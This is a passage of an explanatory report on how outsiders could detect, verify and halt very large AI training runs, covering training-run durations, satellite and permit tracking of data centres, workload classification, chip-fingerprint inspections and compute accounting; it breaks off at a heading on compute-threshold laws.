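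Epoch AI also measured how quickly actual training durations were rising, using 38 language models published since 2020 that ranked among the five largest by compute when they appeared. It fitted a trend to the logarithm of their training times and found that durations grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If the trend continued, durations would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

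Much of the growth came early in the period, when training times rose from 15 days for GPT-3 to 95 for GPT-4. Among the six largest models in the table, training times did not increase over the next two years, but six models are too few to establish that the trend has ended. If training times resumed growing 1.4-fold a year from Grok 3's 90 days, they would reach the limit in spring 2028, about a year after Epoch AI's central estimate.

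If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would not necessarily grow more slowly. Epoch AI expects that developers might respond by building larger clusters faster or by spreading one run across several clusters.

### How well the model fits developers' decisions

In 2023, students working with Epoch AI researchers compared the model with 95 recorded training runs. The longest run lasted six months, which ruled out the strictest limit they tested (5.4 months) but was consistent with the others.

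The students found little evidence that developers chose the length of their runs in the way the model describes. On average, the runs used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years and offered roughly half the performance per dollar of the best available. If developers were trading time against better hardware, shorter runs should have had better chips, but the students found no such relationship except in 2016, a year with only four runs. Longer runs also consistently delivered more computation per dollar, which suggests that many developers could have gained by training for longer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cluster bought for a fixed price automatically delivers more computation the longer it runs.

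Two of the model's assumptions help explain the poor fit. The first is that hardware improves smoothly. In fact, new generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips. The second is that the whole price of the cluster counts towards one run, as though the chips had no use afterwards. Under that assumption, and with Epoch AI's 2025 inputs, a 95-day run achieves about 69% of the maximum value per dollar and a 17-day run only about a sixth. In reality, a company that finishes early uses the chips for its next AI model or for its customers, so it loses far less.

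The students were more than 95% confident that the model misdescribed past decisions, but they still thought its upper limits plausible. They roughly estimated that few runs before 2030 would exceed six months. Epoch AI replied that the argument still gives a convincing upper bound of about a year. It agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. This trade-off favours shorter runs.

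The bound is also less strict than it seems. OpenAI Five, a game-playing system from 2019, trained for 296 days, longer than the central estimate of 8.6 months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* noted that developers can resume from a checkpoint with improved methods. This gives them less reason to delay the start of a run and lets them keep training for as long as the upgrades keep working.

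The larger problem for the intervention argument is that the model gives a maximum length for a training run, while outsiders need to know the minimum. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not cover a developer that rents a small share of the available chips. Such a developer should wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on many more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also mostly rent their chips, but their long contracts and very large runs make them more like owners.

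### Cluster size and the time to act

Dividing the standard run's chip-hours among more chips shortens the run proportionally, as long as utilisation does not fall. The table shows the duration in days.

| H100 chips | At 35% utilisation | At 25% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 167 | 234 | 390 |
| 200,000 | 84 | 117 | 195 |
| 500,000 | 33 | 47 | 78 |
| 1,000,000 | 17 | 23 | 39 |

At a constant rental price, all the runs in a column cost the same, so finishing sooner does not by itself make a run more expensive. But to finish sooner, the developer needs access to a larger cluster and has to take those chips away from other work. Clusters of this size exist. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

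Utilisation is likely to fall as a cluster grows. Training steps must happen in order because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Doubling the chips therefore halves the duration only if each step takes half as long or the run needs half as many steps. Shorter steps leave the chips less time to exchange results, and fewer steps require larger batches of data, which beyond some size improve the model less per token. Reinforcement learning adds further delays because an attempt at a long task must finish before the training program can score it. So a run on a million chips would probably take longer than 17 days, but even at 15% utilisation it would take less than six weeks.

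Suppose outsiders need 60 days from the start of a training run to notice it, establish what it is and obtain an order to stop it. At 35% utilisation, a run on 100,000 chips would have 107 days left when the order arrived, and a run on 200,000 would have 24. A run on a million chips would have ended six weeks earlier. Routine inspections can also miss short runs. Inspectors who visit every 90 days, on dates unrelated to the developer's schedule, have a 93% chance of finding the 84-day run on 200,000 chips in progress, but only a 19% chance of finding the 17-day run on a million.

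The length of a run depends as much on the compute it needs as on the size of the cluster. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used, would take 17 days to train on 200,000 chips, which is not a record-sized cluster. To prevent runs this short, outsiders would have to act on signs that appear before training starts, such as the construction of a very large data centre, which takes about two years.

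A developer that wants to avoid notice might instead train slowly on a small cluster. The limit on how long a run can sensibly last helps outsiders here, because it implies a minimum number of chips. To finish within 8.6 months at 35% utilisation, the standard run needs about 64,000 H100s and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 13,000. These minimums are not strict, because the value of a run declines only gradually beyond its best length. By the model's formula, a developer that trained for twice as long, a little over 17 months, could complete the standard run with 32,000 chips but would lose about a quarter of the value per dollar.

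## What outsiders can see of AI data centres

Before outsiders can act on a training run, they need to know that a large enough cluster exists, that a large run is under way there, and what the developer is training. The first is much the easiest to establish. Sites for the largest clusters usually take more than a year to build, and researchers with no special access estimate the clusters' size from public records and satellite images.

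### Signs in the order they appear

Announcements of financing and construction plans often come first. Companies publish more exact figures in documents for investors, sometimes long after the event. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on one such document, SpaceX's filing for its share offering. According to the filing, the first cluster at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and a 210-megawatt (MW) power supply for computing. The cluster had been running since about October 2025, months before SpaceX filed.

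Chip sales show how much capacity exists worldwide, but not where it is. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three to six months, 12 to 16 million of those were in operation by then. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of that operating capacity, so much of it lies outside the best-known companies.

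American data centres normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly well below that demand. Local governments differ in what they put online, and some publish nothing.

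Data centre construction is visible from space. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images about every three days, sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs when clouds do not block the view. Colossus 1, an older SpaceX site in Memphis, covers 0.39 square kilometres, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion, which is under construction in Louisiana, covers about 11 square kilometres.

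As a building nears completion, observers with sharper commercial images can tell it from a warehouse by its cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, its rows of backup generators, and its electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful for measurement. Nearly all the electricity that chips consume becomes heat, so the capacity to remove heat indicates how much power the chips can use.

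Utilities can measure a data centre's electricity use directly, but outsiders usually see only the equipment, which shows the most power the site can draw. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of that maximum.

### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers turn these signs into numbers. They find sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases, then search images and permits for the exact location. A partial lead can be enough. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county and recognised buildings like ones they had already identified in Indiana.

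The next step is to estimate IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products estimates each unit's capacity from inputs such as the type of unit and the number and diameter of its fans. The overhead arises because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the estimated cooling capacity was 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit for the building converts to about 212 MW.

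If a company has disclosed its chips, the researchers can use a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers other computing equipment. When the number of chips is unknown, the researchers infer the type from what the company was buying about three months earlier, then calculate the number from the power. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations and divide by the H100's rate to get the site's capacity in H100-equivalents. They estimate the cost using the standard figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

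They estimate the power of the whole facility, including cooling, by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better evidence about the site.

### The Abilene site

At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the company Crusoe built the eight data halls and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI used six sources to estimate the power of each building, including cooling, among them the substations, the chillers and company reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers chose 147 MW.

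Crusoe reported 103 megawatts of IT power and 50,000 chips per building. The chips are Nvidia B200s, which companies often list as GB200s. The power and chip figures are consistent if each chip's share of a server draws about 1.8 kilowatts, close to the 1.9 kilowatts that SpaceX's filing implies for the same type of chip at Colossus 2. Each B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so one building has the computing power of about 127,000 H100s. At the standard rate, the building cost $3.9 billion.

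Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* also dates each stage. Land clearing began around 31 May 2024. By June 2025 the first building had its chillers, and Oracle was delivering server racks. An image from 26 September showed cars parked neatly beside the first building and construction equipment still around the second. On 30 September Crusoe announced that the first phase was live, and the researchers concluded that the first building was fully operational.

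Oracle provided a check a year later, when it told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, exactly six times 103 MW. Oracle has given no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI counts them as operational from 1 November 2026 because they looked about seven months behind an earlier building. A quarter of the site's headline capacity of about 1.02 million H100-equivalents is therefore based on extrapolation.

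### Errors in the estimates

Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be half or twice what the cooling model predicts. In practice, the model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values, but this range somewhat overstates its accuracy because the researchers tuned it on the same reference data. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says more cautiously that about 80% of IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

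Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design poses a different problem because it has no obvious fans outside, even though a building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

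### What images add to other records

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checked satellite images against official records at two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's tracker, so it is not a fully independent test of the method.

One site was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". But the images were also inconsistent with its promise to have the site operating by the third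 quarter of 2025, and it later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

The other site was Colossus 1, then used by its owner xAI. Images showed a substation under construction that was about the same size as an existing one with a planned capacity of 150 MW. The author inferred that the new substation would have a similar capacity, and a statement from the local utility supported this. Aerial photographs from April 2025 also showed that xAI had breached its permits by having 35 gas turbines on site when it had permission for 15. The photographs came from a specially commissioned flight, but satellite images could also have been used to count the turbines. An image from October showed 12.

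In both examples, the site's location was already public. The Federation's study concludes that images are good for following construction but poor for finding unknown data centres or monitoring running ones, which change little on the outside.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Outside the United States, researchers often have fewer documents and depend more on satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the growth of a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia, where land clearing began in October 2023. The researchers judged that the first building was operating by June 2025 because images showed coloured streaks over its cooling fans, which moving objects produce in satellite images. In March 2026, water vapour was rising from that building's towers but not from the second building, which still had a crane over it. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked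 outside. A third building followed in August. The researchers also used a local government notice to help estimate when a fourth would open.

Cooling equipment also helped to distinguish AI buildings from others. Construction began in three zones at once, but only two of them later had enough cooling for AI work.

The site has an estimated 170 MW of IT power and an estimated computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that was 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site. The capacity estimate depends heavily on the type of chips inside, which no image shows. Epoch AI assumes they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. With chips like those at Abilene, the same 170 MW would provide the capacity of about 210,000 H100s. A mistake about chip type could therefore affect the estimate more than any error in counting fans.

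### How large the sites are, and how fast they grow

The table compares Horinger and two clusters of 100,000 chips with the five AI data centres that have the most IT power on Epoch AI's list.

| Site or cluster | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
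| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |
| 100,000 B200s | | about 206 | about 255,000 |
| 100,000 H100s | | about 150 | 100,000 |

The figure for 100,000 H100s is based on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which estimates that the servers draw about 130 MW. Other computing equipment brings the total to about 150 MW, and cooling raises it to 180–210 MW. Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a facility needs 2.5 times the power of its chips gives 175 MW for H100s rated at 700 watts each. The figure for B200s is the power of two Abilene buildings.

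The cluster in the standard run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore use about an eighth as much power as the supply at Colossus 2 provides. Its size would not make it stand out among the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, which have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, an average of about 160 MW each.

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. This trend rests on only ten record-setting observations. When the researchers varied the data to reflect errors in size and date, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an older dataset of more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that computing performance doubled every nine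 months.

Growth in the size of the largest AI data centres is likely to pause. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

### Capacity that the tracking misses

Epoch AI's tracker covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it began in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

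Smaller and older sites make up much of the missing half. The researchers look for the largest sites first and think few sites larger than those on their list remain undiscovered, though they could have overlooked one outside the United States. In March 2026, when coverage was 26%, the capacity outside the tracker was about 15 million H100-equivalents, or 150 times the cluster in the standard run.

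The tracker could also miss a cluster big enough for that run. With B200s, the cluster would need only about 80 MW of IT power, and the tracker's threshold for American sites is roughly 100 MW. The power required keeps falling as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites performance per watt improving about 1.6-fold a year, which halves the electricity needed for a fixed amount of computing in about a year and a half.

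A developer might also hide a site. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a government could power a large cluster without using the public grid. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers this relatively straightforward and notes that monitoring the grid requires the cooperation of utilities, which a hostile state would refuse. It recommends combining power data with satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an abnormal amount of electricity. Generating power on site can also create evidence, as the turbines at Colossus 1 did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds inspections of suspect buildings and records from suppliers of specialised data centre equipment.

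With full access to a country's electricity data, a government could find much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied sites of 16 to 2,048 H100-equivalents that might work together on a covert run. Even the smallest would constantly use about 20 times as much electricity as a typical household, which rules out residential meters and makes an undisguised site on a commercial meter easy to spot. Clusters that share a meter with a large factory or office are harder to find. Parshall estimates that checking suspected sites would in many scenarios take around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the American workplace safety regulator carries out. Even if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency, the standard run would need 49 of the largest sites or 6,250 of the smallest.

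A data centre that outsiders have found and measured may not be used for training. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference. A site's user can also change without any change to the building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of the Colossus 1 site's capacity. Such contracts are often secret, and one site may serve several customers at once.

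### How much notice construction gives

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) reported that large sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which the site missed. In early April 2026, a little over 13 months after land clearing began, it had 490 MW of IT power, too little for a gigawatt even with cooling included. It passed one gigawatt by about June. Epoch AI had also expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt in July 2026, but the six buildings Oracle had delivered by September came to only about 880 MW.

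These dates are approximate. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and waits for further evidence if the cooling or power equipment is late. Plans can also change after work starts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene and Microsoft took over the adjacent site.

A developer does not need a gigawatt to begin training, so the time to build the first large cluster matters more than the time to reach a gigawatt. The table compares construction times with how long the standard run would take on the finished capacity at 35% utilisation.

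| Capacity | Time since land clearing began | H100-equivalents | Length of the standard run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, first cluster | Under 8 months | 278,000 | 60 days |
| Abilene, first building | 16 months | 127,000 | 132 days |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | 29 months | 1,019,000 | 16 days |
| Horinger, first three buildings | 34 months | 81,000 | 206 days |

In every case, construction gives outsiders far more warning than the training run does. The warning was shortest at Colossus 2, where xAI saved time by starting from an existing building, but it was still about four times as long as the run. The difference is greatest for the largest sites, because added capacity shortens the run and lengthens construction.

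However, this notice comes only once. After a site opens, its owner can start one training run after another, or rent the chips to a new developer, without further construction that a satellite could record.

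## Telling a training run from other work in a data centre

From the outside, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training one large model, testing hundreds of small ones or answering customers' questions. Cloud companies already hold records that could probably reveal a very large training run by a customer. But a government that distrusts the operator needs access to the chips themselves, and most ways to inspect them without exposing secrets are still in development.

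### Why the same chips can do different work

Training, experiments and inference all consist mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, so an operator can switch a chip between them by loading different software. Many experiments are small training runs, which differ from a final run mainly in scale.

Unlike inference, training involves a backward pass and an update of the parameters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reason that training on a given number of tokens therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference on them.

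The traffic between chips differs even more. A group of dozens to a few hundred chips can run a copy of a model for customers while exchanging little data with other groups. In a large training run, thousands of chips must share corrections to every parameter at every step. At two bytes per parameter, one step's corrections for Reflection's Beam would take up about a terabyte, whereas a 1,000-token answer to a customer takes up a few kilobytes.

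In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expect a frontier pre-training run, seen from outside the software, to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise. In Beam's case, most of the chips were generating attempts, so a sensor on one of them would mostly have recorded inference. To recognise the run as training, an observer would have had to see how those chips were connected to the ones adjusting the parameters.

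### What cloud companies can learn from their own records

Cloud companies collect data about their customers' work for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and interviews with six providers to examine what data these companies hold.

| Information | Examples | Do cloud companies have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, payment details, internet address | Yes |
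| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes |
| Server data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do |
| Contents of the work | Code, training data, model settings | No |

Billing data alone show the maximum size of a run. A customer that rents the standard run's 100,000 H100s for 167 days could perform at most 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with every chip running at its peak rate. The customer may have divided that total among many smaller jobs. Cluster data help to show whether it did, because chips that cannot communicate cannot share a run, while steady traffic among all 100,000 suggests a single large job. Since the customer has to order the chips before training starts, billing data also alert the cloud company to a possible run early enough to ask about it.

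Identifying the type of work is harder than estimating the amount. Earlier researchers trained software to recognise AI jobs with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues doubt that it is ready for commercial data centres, because those researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5% may also be too high when a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies ask large customers to declare what they are running, use the software to check the declarations, and investigate the unclear cases.

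*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two gaps in this research: classifying work without invading customers' privacy, and doing so reliably when customers try to avoid detection. Rahman and Tajdari have since made progress on both. They recorded 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, using only readings that the chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy without access to code or data. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training.

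Accuracy fell when Rahman and Tajdari disguised training in ways that were new to the software, and recovered once they added examples of the same kind. Detection was more reliable on servers with several chips than on single chips, which is encouraging because large runs use many chips. But their largest tests used eight chips, far fewer than a frontier cluster has.

A cloud company's records do not show which model a customer is training, on what data or for what purpose. Records are also not independent when the developer owns the data centre, as Meta and SpaceXAI do at some of the largest sites.

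### What a state could learn only with access

A rival government has little reason to trust readings that pass through the operator's software. Saleh K. (2026) points out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current chips provide few measurements an outsider can rely on. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that a regulator could use their method against a data centre's owner only if the hardware protected the readings from tampering.

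Inspectors could instead attach their own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. The parameter update made training especially easy to recognise. However, the result comes from a single chip, and inspectors using such probes would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

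Even a perfect sensor would show only that a chip was training something. Shavit (2023) observes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a beneficial model and a criminal one can require identical hardware and differ only in their code and data. To learn how much compute went into a particular model, what data it was trained on or what it can do, inspectors need the developer's records and a way to confirm they are genuine.

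### Shavit's inspection scheme

Shavit proposes that chips record traces of the models they train and that inspectors later check a random sample of chips. The scheme has four steps:

1. Governments keep a register of every AI chip and its owner, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips.
2. At random moments, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. It computes a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce. This hash is the model's fingerprint. The chip stores it or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust, and the developer keeps the copy.
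3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register. They check each chip's serial number, collect its fingerprints and look for physical signs of tampering.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer must supply a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors re-run short stretches of the training from one checkpoint to the next and see whether they get nearly the same result.

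The re-runs take place on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides consider secure and that has no outside connections. The developer can load its transcript there, and the inspectors learn whether the run followed the rules without seeing the data or weights.

The number of inspections depends mainly on the share of all chips that took part in the run. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period, s, is:

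s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (M ÷ T)

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−fM))

Here p is the desired chance of finding the run, H is the legal limit in FLOP, a is the number of operations a chip can perform in a day, and C is the total number of chips. T is the length of the run in days, M is the length of the monitoring period in days, and f is the average number of fingerprints a chip records per day.

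q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip reveals the run. H ÷ (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could perform H operations in time T, and dividing by C gives their share of the total. The last bracket is the chance that a chip records at least one fingerprint during the monitoring period. If inspectors check s chips, the chance that none reveals the run is about (1 − q)^s, and solving for s gives the first part of the formula. The factor M ÷ T spreads the inspections over a run that lasts several monitoring periods.

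Now suppose that 100,000 of the world's 20 million chips took part in a run, that every one of them recorded a fingerprint, and that the run lasted one monitoring period. Then q is 0.005, and for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips:

s ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995) ≈ 598

The number rises steeply for smaller clusters.

| Chips in the run | Share of 20 million | Inspections for a 95% chance |
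|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | About 59,900 |

Shavit assumes that each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average and that inspectors draw a new sample every 30 days. About 95% of chips would then have a fingerprint from those 30 days, so inspectors would have to check about 630 chips per sample instead of 598, or roughly 7,700 a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit suggests, eight inspectors could do the work. However, Shavit estimates that finding runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

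A developer cannot avoid detection by finishing quickly, because fingerprints remain after training ends. A million chips could complete the standard run in 17 days, but about 105 inspections afterwards would still give a 95% chance of discovering it. Stopping a run in progress is harder, because fingerprints from before the run passes the limit do not prove a violation, so Shavit's formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors can catch runs earlier by setting a lower limit.

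If the limit were a quarter of the standard run, a cluster of 100,000 chips would pass it on day 42. If inspectors took a sample 30 days later, they would probably find the run with about 95 days left, minus the time needed to check the transcript. A run on a million chips would have ended long before they took the sample.

### Unsolved problems in the scheme

The calculation holds only if inspectors can tell a genuine transcript from a false one, and nobody has yet found a method that is provably secure and needs much less computation than repeating the whole run. Shavit suggests that developers could commit to their data and settings before training begins. That would be difficult for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run.

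Another obstacle is that many AI chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and the world's stock has grown enormously since. AI chips also do unrelated work such as climate modelling. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors can reliably tell such work from training. Inspectors could then establish only that no forbidden run took place on the monitored chips.

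Developers would bear much of the burden. They would lose some computing time whenever chips paused to record fingerprints, and would have to store large transcripts. If Reflection had kept every checkpoint from Beam's pre-training, it would have needed about 14.5 petabytes of storage. Re-running parts of each transcript would take more computing. Shavit notes that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

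### Compute accounting

Instead of looking for traces of a forbidden run, inspectors can ask the operator to show that its chips were too busy with other work to have carried one out. Researchers call this compute accounting, and its basic calculation is:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of confirmed other work

If the unexplained chip-hours are fewer than a forbidden run would need, the run cannot have taken place on those chips. For example, a site with 200,000 H100s has 432 million chip-hours in 90 days. The standard run needs 401 million at 35% utilisation, so the operator could rule it out by confirming just over 31 million chip-hours of other work. At 50% utilisation the run would need only 281 million, so the operator would have to confirm just over 151 million. Inspectors should therefore assume the highest utilisation a developer could plausibly achieve.

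Smaller runs are harder to rule out. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 50% utilisation needs about 56 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for 87% of the site's chip-hours. The calculation also has to include any other sites that could have contributed to the run.

Inspectors would need to count the chips and check their serial numbers to trust the total. They would also need a register of jobs, and evidence that those jobs ran, before they could trust the deductions. They could re-run samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster and use power meters to confirm that some chips were idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes comparing the declared work with an independent total from sensors such as power meters.

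The two totals may differ even when the operator is honest. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that nominally takes 10²⁵ FLOP may require 1.5 × 10²⁵, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains.

The same report describes a simpler kind of evidence. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the corrections that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code, and then count all the chips' time as work other than a large training run. The restriction would also hamper legitimate services that handle images or video, and would become less useful if developers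 learned to train with less communication between chips.

### Which methods are ready

In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | High | Under 1 year | Entry to the data centre |
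| Register of each chip's work | High | Under 1 year | The operator's private records |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Network equipment, but no code |
| Matching power and network readings to approved work | High | Under 2 years | Sensors, and code at the start |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year | Depends on the evidence used |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1 to 5 years | Code, data and checkpoints on a trusted cluster |
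| Secure processor beside each AI chip | Medium | 2 to 5 years | New hardware in a tamper-resistant case |

The report concludes that most of the approaches it reviews still need years of research, but that inspectors can often make up for immature technology with greater access. An inspector who reads the code on a cluster can identify a training run today, but the code and weights may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. The methods that best protect those secrets, such as secure processors, take the longest to develop.

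Proposals for international agreements reflect this difference in readiness. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors but only three include re-running declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would most need are among the least mature. It classes proof of training, the kind of check Shavit's scheme depends on, as plausible but without a working prototype.

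Inspectors could leak trade secrets, and governments could use information from inspections to gain control over companies or other countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends limiting inspections to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, having both sides vet the monitoring devices, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### How far the methods can be trusted

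A national regulator that works with cloud companies is fairly well placed to tell a training run from other work. The companies already know who is renting a very large cluster, can measure how the customer uses it, and have little reason to help the customer hide a run. The regulator mainly lacks a legal requirement for the companies to check and report.

It is less certain that rival governments could identify training runs in each other's data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that inspectors can monitor every chip at a known site and that, if doubts remain, the authorities can shut the whole site down. But they can do that without knowing what the chips were doing, so the argument gives more reason to think that data centres can be controlled than that training runs can be identified. The paper also leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, any of which could keep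 inspectors out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* bases its optimism on several independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that record traffic between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. A government that wanted to hide a run would have to evade all of them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a run and how loyal they are. According to the report, determined governments will probably be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

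New chip features would also take years to spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. On that schedule, a programme begun in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. The paper suggests the more modest goal of ensuring that tampering leaves evidence inspectors could find later, as in IAEA inspections, rather than making chips that nobody can tamper with.

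Random inspections provide no information about chips missing from the register. *How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. According to the paper, they could probably trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The paper uses that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The standard run would need only a tenth as many chips.

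## Laws triggered by the cost or compute of training

Outsiders would have less need for satellite images and sensors if developers had to declare their largest training runs. Several laws impose duties on the developers of very large models, and most apply once training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. A run like the standard case passes these thresholds early. However, the American state laws mostly require disclosure when a model is released, and neither they nor the European Union's AI Act gives officials an express power to halt a run.

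### Why training compute is the usual trigger

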